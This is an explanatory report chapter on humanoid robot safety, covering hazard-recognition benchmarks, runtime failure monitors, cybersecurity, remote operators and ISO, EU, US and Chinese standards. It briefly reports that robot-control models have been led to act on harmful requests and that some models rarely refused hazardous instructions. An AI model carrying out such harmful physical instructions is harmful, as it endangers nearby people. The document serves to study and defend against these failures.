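A robot can hand a small child a hot pan slowly, with a light grip and without touching the child. The safety functions in the previous section measure distance, speed and force, so they would not prevent this. They also would not stop a robot from gently pouring bleach into a bucket of acidic cleaner, which releases chlorine gas. The danger here depends on what the objects are and who is nearby. Google DeepMind's researchers call this side of safety *semantic safety*.

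A few lines of arithmetic can't recognise a hot pan or a child. That takes a person or a large neural network, and engineers would rather not have to trust such a network.

### Rules and training examples

The simplest method is to give the model written rules along with its instruction. *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues, 2025) calls such a set of rules a robot constitution. A broad rule, such as "do not harm people", requires the model to infer that a hot pan can harm a child. A rule about hot pans is easier to apply but doesn't cover other hazards, such as kettles.

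Developers can also train models on examples of good and bad decisions. *EmbodiSafety* (Cui, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) presents 40,000 such examples and 1,632 test tasks, a third of which follow a situation over time.

Another approach is to train the policy on its own movements. *SafeVLA-Bench* (2026) adds safety measurements to simulated tasks that normally record only whether the robot reached the goal. It also uses these measurements to train the π0.5 policy to prefer safer runs. This raised the policy's safety rate on one set of tasks from 85.0% to 90.8%, cutting unsafe runs by about two fifths.

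### The ASIMOV benchmark

Google DeepMind's ASIMOV benchmark tests whether models recognise physical danger. The first version, by Sermanet and colleagues, has 500,000 situations and 3 million instructions, based on real scenes and hospital injury reports. The researchers give the model a situation and an instruction, ask whether carrying out the instruction is desirable, and compare the answer with people's.

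Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?*, used injury reports from about 100 US hospitals to build the second version, ASIMOV-2.0. In one report, a three-year-old had a pill from his grandmother's pill case in his mouth. An AI model turned each report into a short scenario with a possible action, such as telling the grandmother. Five people then answered safety questions about each scenario, and the researchers discarded those on which the five people disagreed too much. Other models generated short videos of accidents and pictures of objects.

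The final test has 319 written scenarios, 287 videos and 164 pictures. The results are for leading general-purpose models of September 2025.

| Task for the model | Material | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Name the most likely injury | text | 92.3% correct, average of three large models |
| Judge whether the risk is highly severe | text | 88.7% correct, average of the same three |
| Judge how an action changes the risk | text | 74% correct, best model |
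| Judge the severity after the action | text | 66% correct, best model |
| Find the last moment to prevent the injury | video | within half a second in 56% of videos, Gemini 2.5 Pro |
| Point only to objects the robot may handle | picture and rule | rule broken in 38.6% to 75% of cases |

The models performed well on knowledge of injuries but worse on predicting the effects of actions. Even the 74% is hard to interpret as a safety figure, because only 41 of the 319 actions made an injury more likely. A model could approve all 41 and still score 87% by getting everything else right.

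In the last task, a rule might be that the robot can lift 10 kg with each arm and must use both arms for anything up to 20 kg. Jindal and colleagues trained a Google robotics model on just 200 extra examples of this kind. The model learned to list every object, check each against the rule and then answer, and it broke fewer rules than any other model they tested. The same process produced the training and test pictures, so some of the improvement may not carry over to a real storeroom.

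Real scenes are also less clear-cut than those in the test, because the researchers discarded scenarios that divided the human judges. This made the answers reliable but removed many of the cases where a robot would most need good judgement.

### From judging a scene to acting in it

The same models recognised risks less accurately in video than in text. Accuracy was 27% lower for Claude Opus 4.1 and 40% lower for GPT-5.

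Newer models score much higher on related tests. In July 2026 Google released Gemini Robotics ER 2, a planning model that directs a separate VLA. It scored 97.9% for following safety instructions, up from 47.2% for the version released in April, and 93.0% for detecting people within a metre, up from 51.1%. These are Google's scores, as reproduced in *Gemini Robotics 2* (Utomo, 2026), a software company's blog post.

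That is still far below what a safety function needs. If a robot encounters people 20 times an hour and every error is a missed person, a 7% error rate means it misses 1.4 people per hour. Google DeepMind's model card for *Gemini Robotics ER 2* (2026) bars customers from using the model for safety-critical work.

A model may also recognise a hazard and carry on. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) reviews earlier tests in simulated homes. In one, models refused only 5–10% of hazardous instructions. In another, even models that were good at perceiving hazards refused almost none. Those tests date from 2024 and 2025, and current models may refuse more often. But a benchmark question directs the model's attention to safety, whereas a robot told to "pass Tom the pan" has to consider safety unprompted.

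The newest version of the benchmark, ASIMOV-Agentic, comes closer to testing this. It measures whether a planning model refuses unsafe tool calls (the commands it uses to work with a VLA), predicts whether a task is possible, and asks a person when it is uncertain (Parada, 2026, *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots*). Google gives the scores in a separate safety report. *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* (Hansen and Xu, 2026) also describes the model stopping a humanoid when a person came near and letting it resume once the area was clear.

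Even when the planner makes the right decision, the policy can carry it out badly. It might put a pan at the back of the stove, as instructed, but leave the handle sticking out over the edge. In Google's tests, the planner scored 74.0% when a person carried out its instructions by remote control and 60.0% when a VLA did, according to Utomo.

ER 2 was also off by an average of 0.96 seconds when it had to find the key moment in a video, such as when to stop pouring coffee. If coffee flows at 50 ml a second, stopping 0.96 seconds late pours an extra 48 ml. Utomo adds that the model's streaming service accepts only one image per second, and a person can walk 1.6 m between images.

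### Detecting trouble and asking for help

A robot that can't judge a situation may still be able to detect that it is struggling. It can use its policy to generate several action chunks from different starting noise and measure how much they differ as an *uncertainty estimate*. This estimate can be too high or too low. When a hand can pass a cup on either side, the chunks differ widely although both paths are fine. In an unfamiliar scene, the chunks may all contain the same wrong movement.

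A *failure detector* can instead use the numbers that the policy's network computes internally. *SAFE* (2025) describes a detector that learns from runs labelled as successes or failures, then scores how likely the current attempt is to fail. The robot raises an alarm when the score passes a threshold.

Developers can set the threshold with *conformal prediction*. *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (2025) outlines a simple version, in which they record the highest score from each run in a set of successful runs. With 99 runs, they use the 95th-lowest of these scores as the threshold. A new successful run then has at most a 5% chance of causing a false alarm, provided it comes from the same conditions as the recorded ones. The method does not guarantee how many failures the detector will catch.

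Conditions at work often change. In *SAFECAST*, Rajaprakash, Prajapati and colleagues (2026) tested failure detectors on a real arm with new objects, clutter and different lighting. They improved a detector by adding runs with distracting objects and reworded instructions to its training and calibration data. On one policy, this raised its F1 score, which combines the share of failures caught with the share of alarms that are correct, from 0.41 to 0.54. Calling every run a failure would have scored 0.73, because the policy failed more often than it succeeded. The comparison is somewhat harsh, since the detector's score is an average over nine thresholds, including poor ones. On a second policy, the improved detector scored 0.81, compared with 0.77 for calling every run a failure.

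In *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features*, Ahmed, Nag and colleagues (2026) report much better results in simulation. They separated the policy's internal numbers into features with readable names, such as "gripper near the bowl" and "gripper about to close". If the second is active without the first, their monitor can report that the policy is about to close the gripper too early. They moved objects around so that 30% of attempts failed. The monitor caught 99% of failures and raised false alarms in 3% of successful attempts.

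They also tested the monitors on a real arm that had to put a pot on a stove and a lid on the pot. The best monitor caught 8 of 11 failures, typically two seconds before the operator stopped the arm, and raised one false alarm. With so few failures, the true detection rate could be anywhere from about 43% to 90%. In a cup-stacking task, the monitor missed every failure that involved the first cup. Nobody has shown that these rates hold for a walking humanoid.

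Even the simulated rates would be a burden on a long shift. If a robot moves 960 bins and fails on 1% of them, the monitor would catch nearly all of the ten or so failures but also raise about 29 false alarms, so three out of four alarms would be false. A person who spends a minute on each alarm could look after about 12 robots.

These detectors also learn to recognize task failure, which isn't the same as danger. A robot that smoothly hands a child a hot pan has completed its task, so the detector has no failure to flag.

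A robot that asks for help also has to wait safely for the answer. The CMU Robotics Institute's *Knowing Their Limits* describes PRISM, a monitor developed with Siemens that warns an operator when a humanoid may be unable to stop safely. The researchers used simulations to find states from which the robot can't safely return to standing with its arms at its sides. Holding an object or standing on a slippery floor can make that return risky, so the robot would do better to ask about the pan before picking it up.

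### Intruders, leaked images and updates

An intruder who takes over a robot can command any movement that its hardware and independent safety functions allow. Sermanet and colleagues point out that the models that control robots have known vulnerabilities. Researchers have also made robots act on harmful requests. Even so, Sárosi found that studies of humanoid safety cover cybersecurity less often than physical safety.

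Taking over a whole fleet is worse than taking over robots one at a time, because every robot can misbehave at once and there may be too few people to respond. The previous section's reliability calculations also don't hold against an intruder, because they assume random faults. An intruder can choose the worst moment and can disable both safety channels if both accept commands from the same network.

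Leaked camera footage can reveal a home's layout, its valuables and when the family is out, or a factory's products and production methods. An owner can restore a hijacked robot's software but can't get copied images back. The best protection is to store few images and delete them early. Encryption protects the remaining images in transit, and the policy can run on the robot itself so fewer images have to leave the building.

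*Signed updates* protect the software. The maker uses a secret key to compute a signature for each update, and the robot installs the update only if the signature matches. Changing a single number in the file breaks the match. The signature has to cover the policy's trained weights and the calibration files as well as the programs, since changing any of them can change how the robot moves.

A valid signature shows that an update was signed with the maker's key, but not that the update is safe. Every robot will accept a faulty update if the maker signs it, or a malicious one if a thief signs it with a stolen key. Makers can limit the damage by updating a few robots first. Suppose a fleet has 500 robots and an update causes an average of one fall per 50 working hours. If five robots get the update first and each works 20 hours on the first day, there is an 86% chance that at least one fall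 occurs before the other 495 receive it.

*Network separation* keeps an intrusion in one part of the system from spreading to the rest. The computer that exchanges images and commands with the outside world shouldn't be able to change the safety controller's program or limits. It can send a command to walk faster, but the safety controller still applies its own maximum speed. Changing that maximum could require a technician to connect a cable, which would slow maintenance but prevent anyone from changing a whole fleet's limits remotely.

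### Remote operators in the home

Some home robots are designed to give strangers access to the home. The California company 1X took pre-orders in late 2025 for NEO, a $20,000 home humanoid. 1X says on its website, as quoted by The NESS (2025), that NEO works autonomously by default and that owners can schedule a "1X Expert" for chores it hasn't learned. The Jerusalem Post reports that 1X's chief executive admitted operators would do most of the work at first. These accounts describe the launch, and NEO may well do more by itself now.

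During a session, an employee at the company's headquarters sees and hears through NEO's cameras and microphones, according to BGR's *Your Future Robot Companion Might Actually Be A Human Stranger*. The operator wears a virtual-reality headset and controls the robot's body, so they can also open drawers. TechRadar's *Neo robot sounds like the answer to our home chore prayers* describes worries that someone could use the robot to search a home while its owner is out.

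Owners have some control through an app, which lets them decide when an operator may take over, blur people in the images and mark areas as off limits. A light on NEO's ear shows that someone is watching, according to Captain Compliance, a privacy company. The Jerusalem Post reports that buyers had to agree to let operators look into their homes, partly to collect training data, while TechRadar quotes a statement that owners can opt out of helping to improve NEO. Both can be true if opting out covers later use of the recordings but not the live view.

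The buyer's consent doesn't cover guests, carers or visiting children. Google's terms for its robotics models are stricter. According to Utomo, they require developers to notify identifiable people and get their consent before those people are around the robot.

The technical protections have limits too. Blurring a person works only when software detects them, and it can hide an expression of pain from the operator. The robot itself has to enforce off-limits areas. If only the operator's program does, an intruder with a different program can ignore them.

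A remote operator judges hot pans and cleaning products much better than current models do, but reacts late. If images take 0.1 seconds to arrive, the operator takes 0.3 seconds to react and the command takes 0.1 seconds to return, the robot begins to slow down only after half a second. In that time, a hand moving at half a metre per second travels 25 cm and a running child covers 1.5 m. NEO also has to keep its balance without the operator and respond safely if the connection drops. Its low weight, about 30 kg, makes a fall less dangerous whoever is in control.

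A remote operator therefore probably reduces the danger from a home robot's poor decisions but does little about falls and sudden collisions. No published figures compare injuries with and without operators. The Robot Report suggests that 1X could make remote work NEO's main purpose, which would put a person in control more of the time. With scheduled sessions, NEO may work unwatched for hours. An operator can then help only if the robot detects a problem and calls, and the best monitor in the stove test missed 3 of 11 failures.

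## Standards and laws that apply to humanoid robots

Laws on machinery set broad duties, for example that a machine must not endanger the people around it. They rarely specify details such as how far from a person a robot must begin stopping. Those details are in *technical standards*, which committees of engineers write and companies usually follow by choice. A new EU law on machines applies from 20 January 2027, but no published safety standard deals fully with robots that can fall when their power goes off, as humanoids can.

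### How a voluntary standard becomes a route to compliance

Most of the relevant standards come from ISO, the International Organization for Standardization. An ISO standard gains legal effect in the EU once CEN, the European standards committee, adopts it and the EU then cites it in its Official Journal. Authorities then presume that a product built to the standard meets the corresponding legal requirements, according to the catalogue entry for ISO's *Robotics* (2024), a draft standard for service robots.

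The presumption applies only to the requirements that the standard covers. The service-robot draft therefore has an annex that matches its contents to the requirements of the new EU law, and another that does the same for the law that the new one replaces.

A maker can also prove safety without a standard for walking robots, but this takes more work because it first has to convince an assessor that its own stopping test is the right one. A standard would prescribe the test, so the maker could simply run it and record the result.

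Standards take years to write. ISO (2026) describes the main stages. A technical committee studies a committee draft until its members agree on it. The next version, the draft international standard, needs approval from at least 75% of the national bodies that vote. A final draft then goes to a confirming vote.

### Why the place of use matters

The standard that applies to a robot depends on its use rather than its shape. According to a guide written for the French trade magazine Robot Magazine and summarised by Le Fil Robotique, the same humanoid can come under different standards on a production line and in a service job. In *The Future of Humanoid Standards*, Prather also starts from how and where people use the robot.

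ISO's drafts distinguish industrial from service settings mainly by public access. They define an industrial environment as a workplace where the public is excluded or has only restricted access. An employer can train the people there, mark the floor and discipline anyone who climbs a barrier, but a shop can't do that with its customers. *Robotics — Safety requirements*, an early ISO draft of rules common to both settings, notes that people of any age or ability may use service robots.

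**ISO 10218:2025** is the main standard for industrial robots. One part covers the robot and the other its application, meaning the robot together with its tools, task and surroundings. The American standard ANSI/A3 R15.06-2025 covers the same topics. ISO 10218's rules on contact with people and on protective stops are useful to makers of humanoids, but Prather describes the existing standards as designed for static, isolated machines. He lists dynamic stability and untrained users among the risks they overlook.

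**ISO 13482** covers service robots in homes and businesses. The current edition dates from 2014. ISO registered the final text of a revision on 24 July 2025, according to its entry for *Robotics — Safety requirements for service robots*. The revision was still unpublished in September 2026, more than two years after national bodies began voting on the draft.

The 2024 draft of the revision is much closer to what a humanoid needs. It has separate clauses on instability while a robot travels, while it carries a load and after a collision. It treats stability control as part of the safety-related control system, and it covers power failure, autonomous decisions, unauthorised use and data privacy. It applies to a robot with several intended uses if any one of them is within its scope. A maker that sells a general-purpose humanoid for factories and homes would therefore have to work with this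 standard as well as an industrial one.

The draft's exclusion of robots that travel faster than 20 km/h may become awkward. Tiangong Ultra, a humanoid from a Beijing research centre, won a 100-metre race in 2026 in 8.64 seconds, an average of nearly 42 km/h. A service robot that could run this fast would presumably need a built-in speed limit for the standard to cover it.

**ISO 25785-1**, *Robotics — Safety requirements for dynamically stable industrial mobile robots*, is the standard most likely to cover a humanoid that walks around a factory. It covers robots with actively controlled stability, whether they have legs or balance on wheels. It was a committee draft in June 2026 and was still unpublished in September. Novanta, a parts supplier that belongs to the working group, says in *How Global Safety Standards for Humanoid Robotics Are Being Built* (2026) that work began in July 2025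 on a three-year timeline, which would mean publication in mid-2028. DIN, the German standards institute, lists 9 January 2026 as the start of the project to adopt the text as a European standard.

The draft excludes homes and other non-industrial places, as well as robots whose operator has sole control of their speed and direction of travel. A humanoid that a person always steers from a headset would be outside its scope, while one that walks by itself and only sometimes needs an operator would presumably be inside. The draft doesn't cover freezers or dangerous loads such as acids or molten metal, among other hazards, so a frozen-food warehouse would need further rules. A separate second part, on fitting these robots into a particular workplace, is planned.

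ISO's general standard, *Safety requirements for industrial mobile robots*, won't fill the gap in the meantime, because it is at an even earlier stage and excludes self-balancing robots. A humanoid on a stable wheeled base could come under that standard, while one with the same arms and head on legs would come under ISO 25785-1.

| Standard | Covers | Status at the last known date |
|---|---|---|
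| ISO 10218:2025 | industrial robots and their applications | published |
| ISO 13482:2014 | service robots in homes and businesses | published; revision awaiting final approval, September 2026 |
| ISO 25785-1 | self-balancing robots in industry | committee draft, June 2026; unpublished in September |
| ISO 26058-1 | other mobile robots in industry | working draft, June 2026 |
| ISO 25874 | requirements common to industry and services | working draft, June 2026 |

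### The IEEE study and the test for legged robots

IEEE's *A Pathway Study For Future Humanoid Standards* (2025) covers the groundwork for humanoid standards in three areas: classifying the robots, keeping them stable, and managing how people interact with them. Classification comes first because a committee has to decide which machines belong together before it can set a limit for them. A test that suits a 30 kg home robot may be useless for a 129 kg warehouse robot. The study is advice for standards writers, so a maker can't certify a robot against it.

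The first published ISO test standard for legged robots, *Robotics — Performance criteria and related test methods for service robots* (2026), approved on 24 July, describes how to evaluate their locomotion performance. Jin reports in *Первый в мире стандарт для шагающих роботов* (2026) that Chinese specialists developed the standard and that its tests include flat ground, stairs, slopes and obstacles.

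A buyer could use the results to compare two robots advertised as able to climb stairs, but ISO states that the document isn't intended for verifying or validating safety requirements. A robot could climb the test stairs perfectly and still have no safe way to stop halfway up when a child runs past. A sales brochure that mentions an ISO test for legged robots could easily mislead buyers about safety.

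An ISO committee draft dated 30 June 2026 also sets quality, security and privacy requirements for humanoid datasets, including those used to train policies and test models. It applies to any humanoid, with legs or wheels, in industry, services or medicine. Better records of the training data could help an investigator find out why a policy failed in a particular scene, though they wouldn't make the robot stop.

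### The EU from January 2027

The EU's Machinery Regulation (2023/1230) replaces the Machinery Directive on 20 January 2027. The AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, has a separate timetable. Changes to that timetable don't postpone the Machinery Regulation, according to Le Fil Robotique.

The guide for Robot Magazine reviewed five ISO texts relevant to humanoids and other legged robots, none of which had been published when the guide appeared in September. If ISO 25785-1 comes out in mid-2028, makers will already have had to comply with the EU regulation for about a year and a half. Even after publication, the standard won't give them the presumption of conformity until the EU cites the European version.

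XPeng, a Chinese carmaker, may be among the first to face this. It plans to deliver its IRON humanoid in the first half of 2027 and bring it to Europe in the second half, with shops and shopping centres as the first users, according to Le Fil Robotique's *XPENG prévoit de livrer des robots humanoïdes en 2027* (2026). ISO 13482 is the obvious standard to apply, since customers will walk past the robot. If the revision of that standard is still unpublished by then, XPeng will have to rely on the 2014 edition and its own evidence about falls.

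The draft revision also gives some idea of how software will be assessed. Its clause on autonomous decisions calls for safe design first, then protective measures, information for users, and verification. Its cybersecurity clause covers access privileges and stable operation. For a robot with a learned policy, compliance with both clauses depends on the installed software version, so every update raises the question of retesting described earlier.

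Even if the maker complies, some duties depend on how an employer uses the robot after delivery. The guide therefore advises companies, before they talk to a supplier, to decide where the robot will work, what it will do and which people it will encounter.

### The United States

American law relies more on general duties. The Occupational Safety and Health Act of 1970 requires employers to keep workplaces free of recognised hazards that are likely to cause death or serious physical harm. An employer would struggle to argue that a falling humanoid is an unrecognised hazard, since both IEEE and ISO have described it in public documents. Someone injured by a defective robot may also be able to sue its maker or seller under state product liability law. These duties apply even without a humanoid standard, but a court often has to decide after the accident what a careful company would have done.

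Voluntary standards give companies an idea of what taking care might involve. Automation World's *New ANSI Standard Completes Industrial Mobile Robot Safety Series* (2026) reports on ANSI/A3 R15.08-3-2026, which sets out what users of industrial mobile robots should do in daily operation, including managing risks and training employees. These practices matter because even a well-built robot can become dangerous when someone moves a shelf into its escape route. Following such a standard helps a company show that it took care, but doesn't guarantee that it will win a lawsuit.

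The most direct federal restriction on humanoids concerns national security. In July 2026 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which authorises devices that use radio, added foreign-made advanced robots to its list of unacceptable security risks. New models of these robots can't get the authorisation they generally need for import or sale, according to Le Fil Robotique's *Les restrictions de la FCC sur les robots* (2026). The measure covers humanoids and four-legged robots that can collect detailed information about their surroundings. It doesn't regulate how safely any robot stops or falls, so it could keep a new Chinese humanoid out of American warehouses even if that robot is physically safe.

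### China

China is writing humanoid standards faster than anyone else. In August 2026, its Ministry of Industry and Information Technology proposed writing at least 100 key standards by 2028, with more than 200 companies applying them. Xinhua's *China proposes formulating at least 100 key standards for humanoid robots* (2026) lists testing, key technologies, applications, safety and ethics among the subjects. The proposal would also give robots unique identifiers, which would help investigators trace a faulty part through a fleet.

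The first six national standards came out in October and take effect on 1 April 2027. RFID世界网's *首批六项人形机器人国标发布* (2026) describes them as recommended standards, so companies can choose whether to follow them. They cover a general framework, perception, planning, motion control, handling objects and testing in simulation. 北京日报's *从“各说各话”到“同尺可比* (2026) gives some of the numbers:

| Subject | Value in the standards |
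|---|---|
| Updates on the robot's own posture | at least 200 per second |
| Time to calculate whole-body motion | at most 20 ms |
| Joint control cycle | at most 1 ms, as a recommendation |
| Stable walking speed on flat ground, unloaded | robot must manage at least 1 m/s |
| Speed near people | at most 0.5 m/s, as a recommendation |
| One-armed grasps of rigid objects | at least 90% successful |
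| One-armed grasps of soft or fragile objects | at least 85% successful |

Most of these are minimum performance requirements that good robots already exceed. The 20 ms limit corresponds to 50 calculations a second, the rate of the NVIDIA and Amazon controllers described earlier. A robot that barely met the 90% minimum would miss 96 of the 960 bins in an eight-hour shift, so a warehouse would want a much better robot.

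The recommended speed near people is the figure most relevant to injuries. 北京日报 calls it a safety red line, but the standard that recommends it is voluntary. If the chest limit for robot arms were applied to a 70 kg walking robot, the robot could move at only 0.35 m/s, which is slower than the recommended speed.

On 16 November, China's Ministry of Industry and Information Technology issued five more standards for the wider industry, covering capability grading, key components and training, according to 中金在线's *工信部发布5项人形机器人标准* (2026).

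A larger change may follow from nine mandatory national standards that the ministry proposed on 2 December (工业和信息化部, *关于公开征求《人形机器人 电气安全要求》等9项强制性国家标准制修订计划项目意见的公示*, 2026). The public can comment from 3 to 9 December on whether to start work on the standards, so makers don't yet have binding limits to design for.

Two of the nine standards concern electrical and mechanical safety. A third, on ethical design, covers much more than preventing injuries. *我国拟制定标准规范人形机器人伦理设计要求* (周 and 张, 2026) reports that a humanoid would have to keep reminding people that it is a robot, ask for confirmation before intimate physical contact, and have a single control that turns off its emotional mode. Makers would have to encrypt biometric data, protect private situations automatically and destroy the data in scrapped robots. They also couldn't design a robot to make its user emotionally dependent on it. In a home,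 the same robot may lift a frail person out of bed and keep them company all day, but European and American safety engineers have mostly treated such ethical matters as separate from machine safety.

### One robot in four places

Suppose a European company buys a two-legged humanoid in February 2027. The robot is 1.81 m tall, weighs 129 kg and can carry bins, stock shelves and tidy rooms. The Machinery Regulation applies to it in all four places below, but the standards that could help show compliance vary by place.

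| Place | Closest standards | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| Fenced factory cell | ISO 10218 for the cell, ISO 25785-1 for the robot | ISO 25785-1 is a draft |
| Open warehouse aisle | ISO 25785-1 | no published standard for the robot, and none for its integration into the site |
| Shop with customers | ISO 13482 | the revision with detailed clauses on stability is unpublished |
| Home | ISO 13482 | the same, with no employer to supervise the robot |

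ISO 10218 already covers guarding for industrial robots, so **the fenced cell** looks like the easiest case. However, a fence designed for a fixed arm may be too close to a humanoid, which can fall. If the humanoid topples like a rigid rod from a metre away, its head hits the fence at about 3 m/s with roughly 190 joules of energy. The fence must be strong enough to take that impact or be placed farther away.

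On many machines, opening the safety gate cuts the power. Cutting a humanoid's power this way would make it fall just as a worker walks in. A worker two metres away needs little more than a second to reach the robot, which may need three seconds to stop and sit down. The gate should therefore stay locked until the robot is sitting.

The standards help least in warehouse aisles, where companies most want to use humanoids. A company can borrow ideas from ISO 25785-1, but it can't claim the presumption of conformity because the standard is still a draft. It also has to assess its own aisles without the planned second part. If the robot needs more than five metres to stop and sit before someone reaches it, the company has to check every blind corner.

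A shop arguably fits ISO's definition of a workplace closed to the public when it is locked at night with only staff inside, but it isn't an industrial environment while customers are there. A maker could approve the robot for stocking shelves at night and forbid daytime use, but someone would then have to make sure staff switch it off before the first customer arrives. A robot approved for both day and night would need evidence that it is safe around customers, including a toddler who runs up and grabs its leg.

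Homes have no safety officer, and visitors get no training. ISO 13482 covers personal service robots, and its draft revision addresses several of the relevant hazards. The maker must still show that the robot is safe around a sleeping baby or a person who can't get out of the way. The existing contact limits, which were measured on adults, won't be enough to show that.

In the United States, the employer's duty would apply in the first three places because people work there. A family at home would rely mainly on the maker's care and the threat of a lawsuit. In China, the voluntary standards could apply in any of the four from April 2027, and mandatory ones would follow only if the ministry completes them.

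### Voluntary standards or binding rules

Peggy Johnson, Agility's chief executive, has made six policy recommendations to the US government. One is to prefer voluntary, industry-led standards and safety frameworks to binding regulation, and to build on work at ISO and two American bodies, NIST and ASTM. The others are to reduce dependence on imported parts, adopt a national strategy, support technician training, support partnerships with schools and colleges, and offer financial incentives to small manufacturers that automate.

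The best argument against writing detailed rules into law is that the rules can be wrong. A law requiring every robot to cut its power in an emergency would have made sense for factory arms, but it would make a walking robot fall. Novanta says the ISO working group wants to define safe outcomes and let manufacturers choose the technical method, because the technology is changing quickly. Contact limits for humanoids are still unknown, so any number a legislature set today would be a guess.

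People at risk from a robot have no say in whether its maker follows a voluntary standard. A company that adds a second safety controller can lose orders to a cheaper competitor that doesn't. The people who write standards also have their own interests. Novanta says that by taking part it learns early what the market expects and where regulation is heading. The Beijing centre that led the drafting of China's motion-control standard also makes humanoids. Its standards lead, 鄂磊, says the minimum performance levels came from discussions with manufacturers and users. Manufacturers know the machines best, but they're unlikely to propose a minimum that their own robots fail.

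Agility has a direct commercial interest too. It is preparing to sell Digit 5 for work without barriers, so a binding rule requiring barriers until ISO 25785-1 is finished would remove the robot's main selling point. Cheaper parts and incentives for buyers would also help its sales. This doesn't make its argument wrong, and Agility would also gain from strict rules if it could meet them before its competitors. But a government shouldn't treat what it says as neutral safety advice.

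Lighter rules might not speed up adoption as much as makers hope, because a factory won't buy a humanoid it can't use profitably, even if there is less paperwork. *Global Sales of Professional Service Robots Surge 24%* (LiveNews.co.nz, 2026) reports that the International Federation of Robotics names safety standards as one obstacle to humanoids, along with high training and maintenance costs and the lack of a strong business case.

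EU law requires makers to build a safe machine, but following the standard that shows one way to do it is optional. For humanoids, this seems better than either fixed numerical limits in law or no obligation, as long as nobody knows the right limits, because engineers can revise a standard without waiting for a new law. Until a standard exists, however, each maker has to argue its own case and each assessor has to judge an unfamiliar machine. Nobody has compared injury rates under the different systems, and with so few humanoids working near people, such a comparison is probably years away.

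## How much evidence is needed before a robot works near people

Most figures that makers publish about their humanoids don't measure how safe people are near the robots. Automation World reported in July 2025 that Digit had shown it could achieve 98–100% availability, which normally means the share of scheduled time that a machine is ready to work. Success rates count finished tasks, so a robot could move all 960 bins in every shift for a year and still fall on someone once.

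Serious injuries are also too rare to show up in ordinary trials. If a robot seriously injures someone once every 10,000 hours on average, a 50-hour trial has a 99.5% chance of ending without a serious injury. In a warehouse with 100 such robots, each working 20 hours a day, that rate would mean a serious injury every five days on average.

### What an injury-free record can prove

Suppose serious injuries happen independently, at a constant average rate of λ per hour. The chance of seeing none in *n* hours is e^(−λn). The 95% upper bound is the rate at which a clean record would have had only a 5% chance:

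e^(−λn) = 0.05, so λ = −ln(0.05)/n ≈ 3/n

Statisticians call this the *rule of three*. It gives the highest rate reasonably consistent with the record, and the true rate may be much lower.

Claims Journal reports a total of more than 65,000 hours for Agility's robots. The article gives no injury figures, but if nobody was seriously injured in that time, the upper bound on the rate of serious injuries is 3/65,000, or about one per 22,000 hours. A single serious injury would replace the 3 with 4.74 and raise the bound to about one per 14,000 hours.

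The table applies the rule to longer records. Its last column assumes 500 robots that each work 20 hours a day. *Digit v5 Humanoid Robot Targets 20-Hour Workdays With Rapid Charging* (Ticong, 2026) reports roughly that many daily working hours as the target for the next Digit.

| Hours without a serious injury | Upper bound on the rate | What that rate would mean for 500 robots |
|---|---|---|
| 65,000 | 1 in 22,000 hours | an injury every 2 days |
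| 300,000 | 1 in 100,000 hours | an injury every 10 days |
| 3 million | 1 in 1 million hours | an injury every 100 days |
| 30 million | 1 in 10 million hours | an injury every 2.7 years |

Those 500 robots would need 300 days to work 3 million hours. A fleet of 50 would need more than eight years.

The barriers around Agility's deployed robots limit this evidence even more than the small number of hours does. Hours in which nobody could come within reach show that the barriers work, but provide very little evidence of how the robot behaves among people. Even in an open aisle, only the time when someone is within reach counts. If that is 5% of the time, 3 million working hours include only 150,000 hours near people.

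Counting completed tasks doesn't help show that a robot is safe near people. Agility Robotics' *Digit Moves Over 100,000 Totes in Commercial Deployment* reports that the robot moved more than 100,000 bins at GXO. If none of those moves injured anyone, the rule of three gives a 95% upper bound of about one injury per 33,000 bins. At 960 bins a shift, the rate could still be as high as one injury every 35 shifts.

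### Injury rates and failure rates

A performance level limits how often a safety function fails, not how often people get hurt. Many failures hurt nobody, and a robot can hurt someone when no part has failed, as reportedly happened when a G1 kicked a boy in Xinjiang.

To get from one rate to the other, engineers have to estimate what happens after a failure. For falls, a simple version is

injuries per hour = failures per hour × share that cause a fall × share with someone in range × share that injure seriously

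The 12 leg actuators in the earlier example had a combined failure rate of 1.2 × 10⁻⁴ per hour. Suppose a tenth of those failures cause a fall, someone is in range 5% of the time, and a fifth of the falls with someone in range cause a serious injury. The serious injury rate is then 1.2 × 10⁻⁷ per hour, or one in about 8 million hours.

This calculation can replace some of the waiting. Engineers can count falls over a few thousand hours, use cameras to measure how often people are in range, and drop a robot onto a crash-test dummy. But the shares may depend on each other. A robot brakes and turns more when people are around, so it may fall more often then. If someone were in range for half of all falls instead of 5%, the injury rate would be ten times as high.

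### A safety case for moving bins in a shared aisle

A *safety case* is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated place. Habli, Hawkins and colleagues (2025) take a whole-system approach to building one for AI in *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases*. Their university, York, has separate methods for assuring autonomous systems and their machine-learning parts. Hawkins and McDermid (2026) apply the whole-system approach to factory vehicles and humanoids in *Assuring the safe deployment of AI-enabled robotics in industrial contexts*. The outline below follows the same general idea for five humanoids in one warehouse, with illustrative thresholds.

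The case begins with the intended use. The robots are 1.81 m tall, carry bins of up to 10 kg on a dry, level floor and walk at no more than 0.5 m/s when people are near. Only trained adult workers may enter the aisle. The main claim is that the robots will seriously injure someone less than once in a million working hours. For five robots working 20 hours a day, that means less than one serious injury in 27 years. A company with 500 robots might want a stricter target, since the same rate would allow three or four serious injuries a year.

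The hazards include falls, blows, trapped hands, dropped bins and battery fires. Maintenance needs a separate entry in the hazard list. According to The Machine Record, the worker killed in 2018 had entered the robot cell to adjust a sensor, then asked the operator to restart the machine so he could check the repair. A technician kneeling beside a humanoid with a faulty knee faces a similar risk, and the fault may prevent the robot from sitting down.

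The safety controller caps the robot's speed and makes it sit down before a person comes within falling range. By the earlier calculation, the system has to detect an approaching worker more than five metres away, which requires sensors on the building at blind corners. Somebody then has to test whether each of these safety functions works.

| Claim | What would support it | Evidence in December 2026 |
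|---|---|---|
| The safety controller meets PL d | failure data for its parts, tests with deliberate faults | reported for the earlier Digit; no certificate reported for Digit 5 |
| The detector misses at most one person in 20 million encounters | labelled images, staged encounters, a second set of sensors | not supported |
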